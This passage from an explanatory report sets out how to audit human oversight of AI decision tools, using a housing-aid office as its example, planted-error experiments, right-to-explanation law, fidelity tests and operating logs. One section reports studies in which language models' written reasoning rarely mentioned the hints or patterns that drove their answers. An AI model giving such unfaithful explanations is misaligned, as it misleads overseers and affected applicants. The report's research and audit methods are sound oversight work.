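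The tester could use the live error rate in the test, but this may take too long. At six minutes a file, a test with 40 errors takes 80 hours (800 files) at an error rate of 5 per cent, compared with 20 hours at 20 per cent. As a compromise, the tester could estimate d′ at the 20 per cent rate, then run a smaller test at the live rate to see how far the threshold moves.

The quality of the tool can also affect people's effort. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to interact better with it and improved their performance, and the more experienced recruiters drove this effect. Officers may therefore learn to watch the tool more closely in a test full of errors than they would in their normal work.

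Knowing about the test has a similar effect. Officers may read more carefully, which raises d′, or reject more recommendations because they expect traps, which moves the threshold. The tester can at least keep the usual conditions, such as the normal time per file and a late-afternoon session. She can also compare review times in the test with those in the operating logs. If officers take nine minutes a file in the test and four at work, the test probably overstates their usual hit rate.

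### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, and the results vary widely. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups were significantly more likely to discount correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system hasn't alerted them. A housing officer who clicks "accept" under time pressure may be more like someone making that kind of error than someone who actively changes her mind on a machine's advice.

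Findings from studies of judicial decisions are also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. It also cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, but rates the overall evidence as weak because more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

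The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. So if housing officers must write a justification for every override, the test should require one too. A test with only a "reject" button would measure whether officers notice errors, but would probably overstate how many they correct in their normal work.

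Training does not necessarily protect overseers from errors in AI suggestions. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI before they assessed six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

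Physicians with flawed suggestions lost the benefit of good advice and may also have been misled by bad advice. The trial cannot separate the two effects because it had no group working alone, a weakness that a housing office could easily repeat. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline, which is much better evidence that the advice itself did harm.

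A result from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had used a chatbot's preparatory work with notes by physicians who had not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot. But the trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how many the physicians would have caught.

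Earlier results from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, help to explain the variation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. This is another reason for the housing office to measure how well officers decide without the tool.

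The largest drop in accuracy comes from a mammography study. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Twelve errors in 40 is a high rate and the AI was simulated, so the results don't carry over directly to a clinic. But a tester can copy the initial run of correct suggestions, because housing officers will also have seen the tool be right many times before it makes an error.

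### Experiments with discriminatory advice

Discrimination is harder to plant than a miscalculated income, because a single refusal may look reasonable until it is seen alongside other decisions. Researchers therefore compare how people treat similar applicants from different groups.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Participants saw five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's aim. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90 per cent of the time.

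The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan each time. One group decided alone, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans.

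Participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points better, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, participants discriminated against men. This discrimination disappeared with the fair AI, but the generic AI led them to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians. An auditor who looked only at how often participants agreed with the AI would have concluded that they were suitably independent of it and missed the effect on women.

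The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. A provider might offer such a warning to satisfy the AI Act's duty on awareness of automation bias, and here it did not prevent discriminatory outcomes. However, participants' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI completely. The experiment may therefore partly measure whether people will give up money to avoid discriminating, which is still relevant to workplaces with performance targets. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

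The housing office could adapt these designs by preparing pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name. The tester plants the same wrong refusal in both files and gives them to different officers. If officers correct 80 per cent of the refusals for one group of names and 60 per cent for another, they are treating applicants unequally, even though the planted errors were identical. With 40 files in each group, a difference of this size could be due to chance, so the office would need a larger sample or several rounds.

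### Should oversight be shown to work before a system is used?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argues that agencies should have to produce this kind of evidence in advance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that such policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to frontline staff.

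Green proposes that an agency should justify using an algorithm at all and show with empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve this justification before the agency adopts the system. The most important part of the proposal is that it shifts the burden of proof to the city, which would have to show that its housing officers catch errors, whereas critics now have to show that they miss them. If the city couldn't show this, it could not cite the officers' review as a safeguard.

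Cost is the most obvious objection, and Langer and colleagues regard it as serious. In the housing office, a test with 200 files takes 20 hours, or 2 per cent of the 1,000 hours that officers spend on reviews each month. Preparing files and analysing results might double or triple this, which still seems reasonable for a system that decides who can pay the rent. Estimating the hit rate to within 5 percentage points would take much longer, because the office would need about 320 wrong recommendations. If one in five is wrong, that means 1,600 files and 160 hours. A small town with three officers could hardly do this, although several towns that use the same tool could share the work.

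Shared results may not transfer, because officers in another town may have more time, better records or a less hostile manager. Langer and colleagues add that overseers need different skills in different settings, since watching an autonomous vehicle requires sustained attention, while hiring or credit scoring may require training in ethical reasoning. They suggest that oversight requirements may have to rest on meta-analyses that combine many studies. A meta-analysis could show the city which designs tend to work, but not whether three particular officers have enough time on a Friday afternoon. It would make sense for the provider to run a large test with people from several towns, and for each office to run a small one under its own working conditions.

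A test before launch may also fail to predict later behaviour, because the officers have never used the tool and may change how they act as they get used to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back. Green's rule would therefore need a repeat test after some months of use. The initial test is still useful, because if officers miss most errors in a quiet test room, there is little reason to expect them to do better under pressure.

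The lack of a pass mark is a harder problem. The office can at least calculate a minimum from its own figures, since officers have to correct more errors than they create. When 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the hit rate must be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. The officers in the example have a ratio of seven, so they would fail even though they catch most of the errors.

That minimum treats all wrong decisions as equally bad, which few people would accept for housing aid. When the tool recommends refusal, a missed error leaves a family without aid, while a false alarm costs the city some money. Suppose 5 per cent of the refusals are wrong, and the city considers a wrong refusal three times as bad as a wrong grant. The required ratio for these cases then falls from 19 to about 6.3, and the same officers would pass. The city can't derive this factor from statistics. It should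 choose the factor before the test, because afterwards it will know which values let its officers pass.

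## Evidence from tests of explanations

An overseer may use an explanation of an AI system's output to spot an error before the decision, and the affected person may use it to contest the decision afterwards. In the housing office, "refuse, 0.82, main factor: income" may be enough for an officer, because she can check the payslips in the file. An applicant who finds the same line in her letter does not learn which income figure the office used or what the limit was.

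Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the overseer be able to interpret the system's output correctly. Other provisions give the affected person a right to an explanation.

### What the law gives the affected person

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But according to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score the company disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

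The CJEU held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation's main purpose is to let people contest the decision, so it must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

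The words "actually applied" matter most for an audit because a clear explanation can still be false. The customer would have found it hard to check hers. A court-appointed expert had proposed giving her the formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, but the CJEU did not make such a list a general requirement. An auditor with a test copy of the system can check an explanation much more easily by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes.

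The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, citing the SCHUFA case, notes that these include a score on which another party "draws strongly". The right does not apply when a housing office's officers really decide each case.

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply to such an office because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't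 apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where other EU law already provides the same right.

An opinion published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect beside the GDPR right. It could matter a good deal for the housing office, since the GDPR right no longer applies once officers exercise real judgement. But Article 86 does not mention contesting a decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions. That is a sensible interpretation of "meaningful", but so far it is only an interpretation.

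It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August. A deployer could argue, however, that no system is formally high-risk before December 2027, because the rules classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III.

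Two national courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thought in May that neither reference could succeed on that basis yet. One question, which EU Law Radar reproduces from case C-245/25, is whether an organisation satisfies the article if an expert has verified the system's result from professional experience. If so, the housing office might be able to tell every applicant that an officer had checked the case, and they would still not know what to dispute.

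### Fidelity: changing the inputs

An explanation has fidelity if it reflects what drove the output. To check this, the tester changes the inputs mentioned in the explanation, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the output changes. She then does the same with inputs the explanation leaves out.

Suppose the housing tool recommends refusing an applicant who earns 1,900 euros a month, and gives the reason "income too high". The tool recommends refusal whenever its score is above 0.50. In the test copy, the tester gets these results:

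| Monthly income (euros) | Postcode | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | Applicant's own | 0.82 | Refuse |
| 1,400 | Applicant's own | 0.82 | Refuse |
| 900 | Applicant's own | 0.81 | Refuse |
| 0 | Applicant's own | 0.81 | Refuse |
| 1,900 | Neighbouring district | 0.34 | Grant |
| 900 | Neighbouring district | 0.33 | Grant |

The applicant would have been refused even with no income, and she would have received a grant with her real income if she had lived a few streets away, so the stated reason is false. An officer who trusts it will check the payslips, find that the income figure is correct, and approve the refusal. The applicant may spend weeks collecting proof of a lower income, which could not have changed the recommendation.

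The scores are useful because they can show that an input matters even when the recommendation stays the same. If the score had fallen from 0.82 to 0.55 as income fell, income would have been a real factor, but not strong enough to change the recommendation by itself.

The tester has to rule out some innocent causes before she reports this. The tool may read income from the payslips and ignore the form, so she has to change the figure in every document that contains it. If the tool's output varies between identical runs, she needs to repeat each row several times. Postcode may also have a legitimate role, for instance if the city sets a different rent ceiling for each district. The correct explanation would then be "rent above the ceiling for your district", and an explanation citing income would still be false. If no such rule exists, the tester has found a possible case of discrimination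 as well as a false explanation.

Changing one input at a time can mislead too. If the tool refused people for high income and, separately, for certain postcodes, it would still refuse an applicant with both when the tester changed only one. The tester should therefore also change inputs in pairs.

One file shows that an explanation can be false, but not how often such explanations are false. The tester could take 100 refusals that name income, set the income far below the limit in each, and count how many scores fall substantially. If 70 scores fall that much, the explanation is probably false in between 22 and 40 per cent of such refusals.

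A supplier may object that "income too high" was a valid reason for refusal under the city's rules. A late draft of the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 on explainability distinguishes two kinds of explanation (ISO/IEC, 2025). A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no claim about what affected the system. A supplier could therefore truthfully claim to provide explanations in the draft's sense while the tool based its decisions on postcodes, but the CJEU's wording, "actually applied", requires a rationale.

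The letter may also give the officer's reasons, which can differ from the tool's. If she worked out the income herself and found it above the limit, the letter is accurate even though the tool's explanation was not. An auditor should check what she did before concluding that the office misled the applicant.

### Reasons written by language models

If the tool uses a large language model, it can explain its answers in fluent sentences. The model generates these explanations in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached an answer.

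In a 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to answer "(A)", but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models by adding hints to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, so a tester needs results for the version the office has installed.

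An auditor can ask the model what change to the file would reverse its answer, make that change, and run the file again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test of faithfulness and also measures how small the change is and how far the model's evidence overlaps with what human annotators would cite. The change should be small because rewriting the whole application would probably reverse the answer too, but would tell the applicant nothing. An auditor should be careful with the overlap measure, because most people would cite income in a housing case, which is why the false explanation above is so believable.

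*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits the explanation and leaves the file unchanged. The model first answers with its own explanation as supporting text. It then rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and a fresh session answers again with the new text. If the answer switches as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. The test is easy to automate, but a model that follows whatever text it is given would readily pass, and that tendency would itself be a fault in the housing tool.

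Unreliable explanations can still be of some use. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people who read a model's explanations were better at predicting its answers to altered questions, though the benefit varied with how the questions were altered. A tester could run the same exercise with officers, but she would have to change postcodes as well as incomes. If she changed only features that never affected the tool's output, she would learn little about whether officers understood it.

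### Usefulness to overseers

To find out whether explanations help officers catch errors, the tester compares their decisions on the same files with and without explanations. No officer should see a file twice, because she would remember it, so the tester splits the officers into two groups and the files into two sets. Every officer reviews both sets, but the first group gets explanations only for set A and the second only for set B. This way, every file is reviewed both with and without an explanation.

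Both conditions include the tool's recommendation. The wrong recommendations should carry the explanations that the tool itself produces for them, because a tester who writes her own decides in advance how convincing they are. She needs right recommendations as well, so that she can measure false alarms. The table shows three possible results, with live figures for 10,000 recommendations of which 500 are wrong:

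| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Tool's errors missed in a live month | All wrong decisions in a live month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 0.50 | 0.10 | 250 | 1,200 |
| With explanation: better detection | 0.70 | 0.10 | 150 | 1,100 |
| With explanation: more trust | 0.35 | 0.05 | 325 | 800 |
| With explanation: more suspicion | 0.65 | 0.20 | 175 | 2,075 |

Officers make the fewest wrong decisions when the explanation increases their trust in the tool, because they overturn fewer correct recommendations. But they also miss 75 more of the tool's errors, so the explanation has made them worse at the job the law gives them, which is to catch those errors.

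### What experiments have found

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the "more trust" result. In the study, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Short written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall accuracy rose slightly but stayed below 67 per cent in all four groups, so participants would have done better by accepting every piece of advice.

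Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate assessments based on the photos and on the technical data. These participants overrode wrong advice less often, in 35.8 per cent of cases compared with 41.9 per cent. They became more willing to follow the AI when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Disagreement did not change their decisions. A housing tool that displayed "payslips: refuse" beside "household data: refuse" could have the same effect.

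Other experiments also found more trust without better judgement. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on accurate predictions than on inaccurate ones. Explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones, and did not improve people's accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports accuracy of 37.0 per cent without help, 49.8 per cent after people saw the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after they also read its explanation, while their confidence increased. The explanation may have had less effect because it came last, when many participants had probably made up their minds.

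Experience with AI may affect how people respond to its suggestions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI contradicted a person's first choice. With text explanations, people new to AI switched to its suggestion 76.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. People with AI experience switched 51.1 and 36.9 per cent of the time. They were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but they also rejected nearly half of the right ones. An office should therefore test new and experienced staff separately.

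The main counter-evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), the explanations showed relevant passages from the evidence and described how they contributed to the AI's verdict or its certainty. Participants who read these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than participants who had none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that participants found the explanations helpful even though over-reliance did not change. If officers praise a tool's explanations in a survey, that is therefore weak evidence that the officers catch more errors.

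These results fit a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. In many of the experiments, people had little means of checking the AI's reasons. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim independently. Housing officers can often do this if the explanation identifies a document to check, as in "Income 2,400 euros, see March payslip, line 6" rather than "income too high". This kind of explanation seems more promising, but it can also mislead if line 6 is a one-off bonus, and *Show me the evidence* warns that selectively chosen evidence could be highly persuasive.

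### Usefulness to affected persons

The test for applicants checks whether they can say what to dispute or correct. The tester writes refusal letters for invented cases that each contain a known mistake, gives the letters to people similar to the office's real applicants, and asks what they would challenge and which document they would send.

Suppose the tool counted a one-off bonus of 600 euros as regular pay. One letter says that the office refused the application "after an overall assessment of your circumstances". Another says that the office counted a monthly income of 2,400 euros, that the limit for the household is 2,000, and that an income at or below the limit would have qualified. The tester gives each letter to 40 people, along with the invented applicant's payslips. If 5 readers of the first letter and 28 readers of the second identify the bonus, the second is clearly better,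 but 12 of its readers still couldn't find the mistake. The tester should ask those 12 what they thought the letter meant, since a plainer sentence may fix the problem.

Some letters should describe correct refusals. Otherwise a letter that made everybody want to appeal would score very well, even though it would lead some applicants to waste time on hopeless appeals. The participants should also include people who read the language poorly or have little experience with official letters, because the GDPR requires information to be intelligible and law students would understand almost any letter.

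The fidelity test has to come first, because the letter may give income as the reason when the tool decided by postcode. In that case, all 40 people may correctly explain how to dispute the income figure, but none of them would get the decision overturned by doing so.

### What the standards offer a tester

ISO/IEC TS 6254, the explainability specification published in September 2025, is most useful for its vocabulary. Its draft defines "behavioural accuracy", which is close to fidelity, as the match between the outcomes to which an explanation leads and the system's actual decisions. It defines "simulatability" as people's ability to work out the output in their heads from the information provided. The draft also has a clause on evaluating the explainability component and an annex with headings on over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, the risk that the experiments illustrate. The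 specification describes methods and gives guidance on choosing them, but it doesn't set a minimum share of explanations that must be accurate.

IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, is easier to turn into a test. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, a system reaches level 3 if it can briefly explain its most recent action on request, and level 4 if it can also explain what it would do in a situation the user describes. A housing tool at level 4 could explain what would have happened with a different income, which is the kind of information the CJEU had in mind. IEEE also defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, so a justification unrelated to those causes would not qualify. However, the levels only describe which functions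 a system has and don't measure how well those functions help people.

Of the three, the European draft prEN 18229-2, on transparency, is the most likely to gain legal weight, because it belongs to the same CEN/CENELEC series as the draft on human oversight. According to its abstract, it contains both requirements and guidance, applies to all sectors and, like the oversight draft, mainly addresses providers. A pass mark for the tool's own explanations would fit in this draft. But the deployer must give the explanation that Article 86 requires, and a general standard can hardly anticipate what applicants in a particular city will understand.

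The office and the auditor therefore have to agree on pass thresholds before the test. They can be strict about fidelity and treat every sampled refusal whose explanation gives a false main reason as a nonconformity, because the tester can establish this without participants. For officers, a reasonable minimum is that they catch at least as many errors with the explanation as without it. If they catch fewer, the office should remove the explanation from the screen, or at least show it only after the officer has recorded her own view.

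## Evidence from operating logs: override rates and review times

Operating logs record what officers do when nobody is testing them. They cover every case, so an auditor can study thousands of decisions without taking up the officers' time. But logs don't normally show which decisions were right, and without that information the override rate, the most commonly quoted figure, means very little.

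### What the log has to contain

The draft standards on logging deal with events of many kinds. To analyse oversight, an auditor needs five particular entries for each case, all with the same case number:

| Entry | Example from the housing office | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's output | "Refuse, 0.82", version 4.3, shown at 10:14:05 | If the final decision overwrites the recommendation, every case looks like agreement |
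| The human decision | Grant, officer 17, at 10:19:40 | Shows who decided, and in which direction they changed the output |
| Time spent | File open for 5 minutes 35 seconds, payslips opened | Shows whether a review was possible at all |
| Reason | "Tool counted a bonus as regular pay" | Separates a corrected error from a different view of the same facts |
| Later correction or appeal | None so far | Gives some indication of whether the decision was right |

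The log should also keep earlier outputs. Suppose an officer notices a wrong income figure, corrects it, reruns the tool and accepts the new recommendation. She has caught an error, but a log that stores only the last recommendation would show her agreeing with the tool.

### Two hundred overrides

Suppose officers override 200 of the month's 10,000 recommendations, an override rate of 2 per cent. The tool was wrong in 500 cases. How well the officers did depends on where their overrides fell:

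| Overrides of wrong recommendations | Overrides of right recommendations | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong decisions in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 300 |
| 150 | 50 | 30% | 0.5% | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 20% | 1.1% | 500 |
| 10 | 190 | 2% | 2% | 680 |

In the last row, officers reject right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so they do no better than picking 200 files at random. The office ends up with 180 more wrong decisions than if they had accepted every recommendation. A manager who saw only the 2 per cent override rate could not distinguish this office from the one in the first row.

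The override rate limits how many errors officers can have caught. With 200 overrides, they caught at most 200 of the 500 errors, so at least 300 got through. An auditor with a good estimate of the tool's error rate can therefore sometimes show that oversight misses many errors without knowing which ones they were. A high override rate does not show that oversight catches many errors, because all the overrides could be mistakes.

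The override rate is more informative when split by direction and by officer. If 190 of the 200 overrides turn grants into refusals, officers are mostly checking for overpayment, and wrongly refused applicants get little protection. If the office assigns files at random and, over a year, one officer overrides 6 per cent of recommendations while another overrides none, they are applying different standards to similar files. An auditor can't tell from either pattern which decisions were right, but can use both to choose which files to examine.

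### Comparing the log with the planted-error test

In the planted-error test, the officers had a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. At live volumes, these rates would produce 1,300 overrides a month, 350 of wrong recommendations and 950 of right ones, but the log records 200.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Even if both rates were at the low end of their confidence intervals, which allow for the clustering of each officer's judgements, the test results would imply about 570 overrides. An improvement in the tool can't explain it either, because a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would produce 1,000 overrides even if every recommendation were right. So the officers must be behaving differently at work than they did in the test.

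This need not mean that they have become careless, since errors are rarer at work than in the test. If the officers could still tell right recommendations from wrong ones as well as they did in the test, but had become cautious enough to make only 200 overrides, they would override about 130 wrong recommendations and 70 right ones. The office would then make about 440 wrong decisions, close to the best these officers could achieve if all errors count equally. But officers who chose at random which recommendations to override could also make 200 overrides. To find out which explanation is closer to the truth, the auditor has to establish the right answer in a sample of real cases.

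### Seconds per case

Override rates don't show whether reviewers assessed each file, but review times can sometimes rule it out, because nobody can assess a file they had no time to read. The best-known example comes from Cigna, a large US health insurer. Its PxDx software checks whether Cigna covers the billed test or treatment for the diagnosis on the bill. The US news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

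Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 30,000 hours at six minutes each. One former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 denials in about ten seconds. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

Cigna disputes this account. In July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) objected to "media misrepresentations" and described PxDx as software that uses neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In a longer reply, the company says that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it takes place after treatment, and that 94 per cent of the claims are paid automatically. According to Cigna, medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and the treating physician can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code.

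The 94 per cent figure covers claims that the software paid without a doctor, so it doesn't rebut the allegation about what doctors did with the rest. To calculate an override rate, an auditor would need to know how many mismatched claims the doctors decided to pay, but the spreadsheet that ProPublica saw seems to list only denials. The housing office could create the same confusion if the tool paid simple grants automatically and the office counted them as cases where officers had agreed with it.

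In April 2025, US judge Dale Drozd allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to go ahead, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The health plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Drozd rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling only on whether the claims were plausible enough to proceed. The parties were still taking evidence and proposed to begin written arguments on class certification in late October, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed with the US District Court for the Eastern District of California on 24 August.

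Most review times are harder to interpret than 1.2 seconds. In the housing office, an average of four minutes could mean that officers spend about four minutes on every file, or that they spend eight minutes on half of them and ten seconds on the rest. The auditor should therefore look at the whole distribution. Long times are also ambiguous, since an officer may have left the file open during lunch. It helps to know which documents she opened, because an officer who never opened the payslips cannot have compared them with the recommendation. For batch approvals, the log should show how many cases each click covered.

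### Unchanged scores in Spain and unchanged profiles in Poland

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess how likely a woman who has reported domestic violence is to be attacked again. An officer completes a questionnaire and the software assigns a risk level, which determines what protection she gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers leave the assigned level unchanged 95 per cent of the time. It concludes that they treat the level as more than a recommendation and delegate their judgement to it.

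The conclusion may be right, but the figure alone can't support it. Officers would also accept 95 per cent of scores if the software were wrong in 5 per cent of cases and they corrected every error. Elsewhere, Eticas gives the figure as "95% of police officers", which is a different claim, because every officer could have changed one score in 20. The figure comes from a 2014 thesis, and the Spanish government has revised the protocol several times since. Yet the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* still cites a 2014 study for the same 95 per cent. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the government has not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and has refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit. Eticas had to work without access to the code or the data.

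The rules also determine what an override rate can measure. The current protocol, set out in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. It gives the officer the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. But after the automatic classification, officers may only raise the risk level, based on signs that the questionnaire doesn't capture. An officer who thinks the level is too high cannot record an override, and nobody can raise a case that is already at "extreme". An auditor should exclude the extreme cases from the denominator and shouldn't assume that officers agreed with the other scores they left unchanged.

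Officers can also complete the questionnaire as often as necessary before the report goes to court, within a 72-hour limit, but only the last version goes into the official report. An officer who learns something new and changes an answer may change the risk level without overriding anything. This is the same problem as the corrected income figure in the housing office, and the auditor needs the earlier versions to detect it.

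In Poland, where the employment services sorted jobseekers into three profiles, overrides were even rarer. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that staff changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. According to HIIG, a German institute for internet research, the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile, apart from any pressure from local managers. The profile mattered because people in the third had less chance of receiving assistance. That profile contained 33 per cent of the unemployed, while the second contained 65 per cent and the first 2 per cent.

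The override rate is a poor guide to what staff think of a system. Polish job centres had a very low override rate, but in an official evaluation described in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. These were the views of whole offices, and a profile can be useless without being wrong. Finding out why people leave an output unchanged usually requires asking them.

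### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend the next step in the cases of people who may have to leave the country. In November 2024, the Guardian described training manuals that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation, but only had to click a button and confirm that other Home Office systems were up to date to accept one. The Home Office said that a caseworker reviewed every recommendation.

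By this description, rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. The manuals don't show how often this leads officials to accept a bad recommendation, but experiments have found that people correct fewer errors when a correction takes extra work. If a housing officer takes four minutes to write a reason, the 1,300 overrides predicted by the planted-error test would add 87 hours of work a month.

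An auditor can measure the difference between the two routes by following both in a test copy, counting the clicks and compulsory fields, and comparing the times with those in the log. The written reason is worth keeping because it helps the next officer and anyone who hears an appeal. The office could ask for a short reason whether officers accept or override, or ask for one in a random sample of acceptances. The auditor would then also have some record of why officers agreed, which a log like the Home Office's lacks.

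### A software fault in Allegheny County

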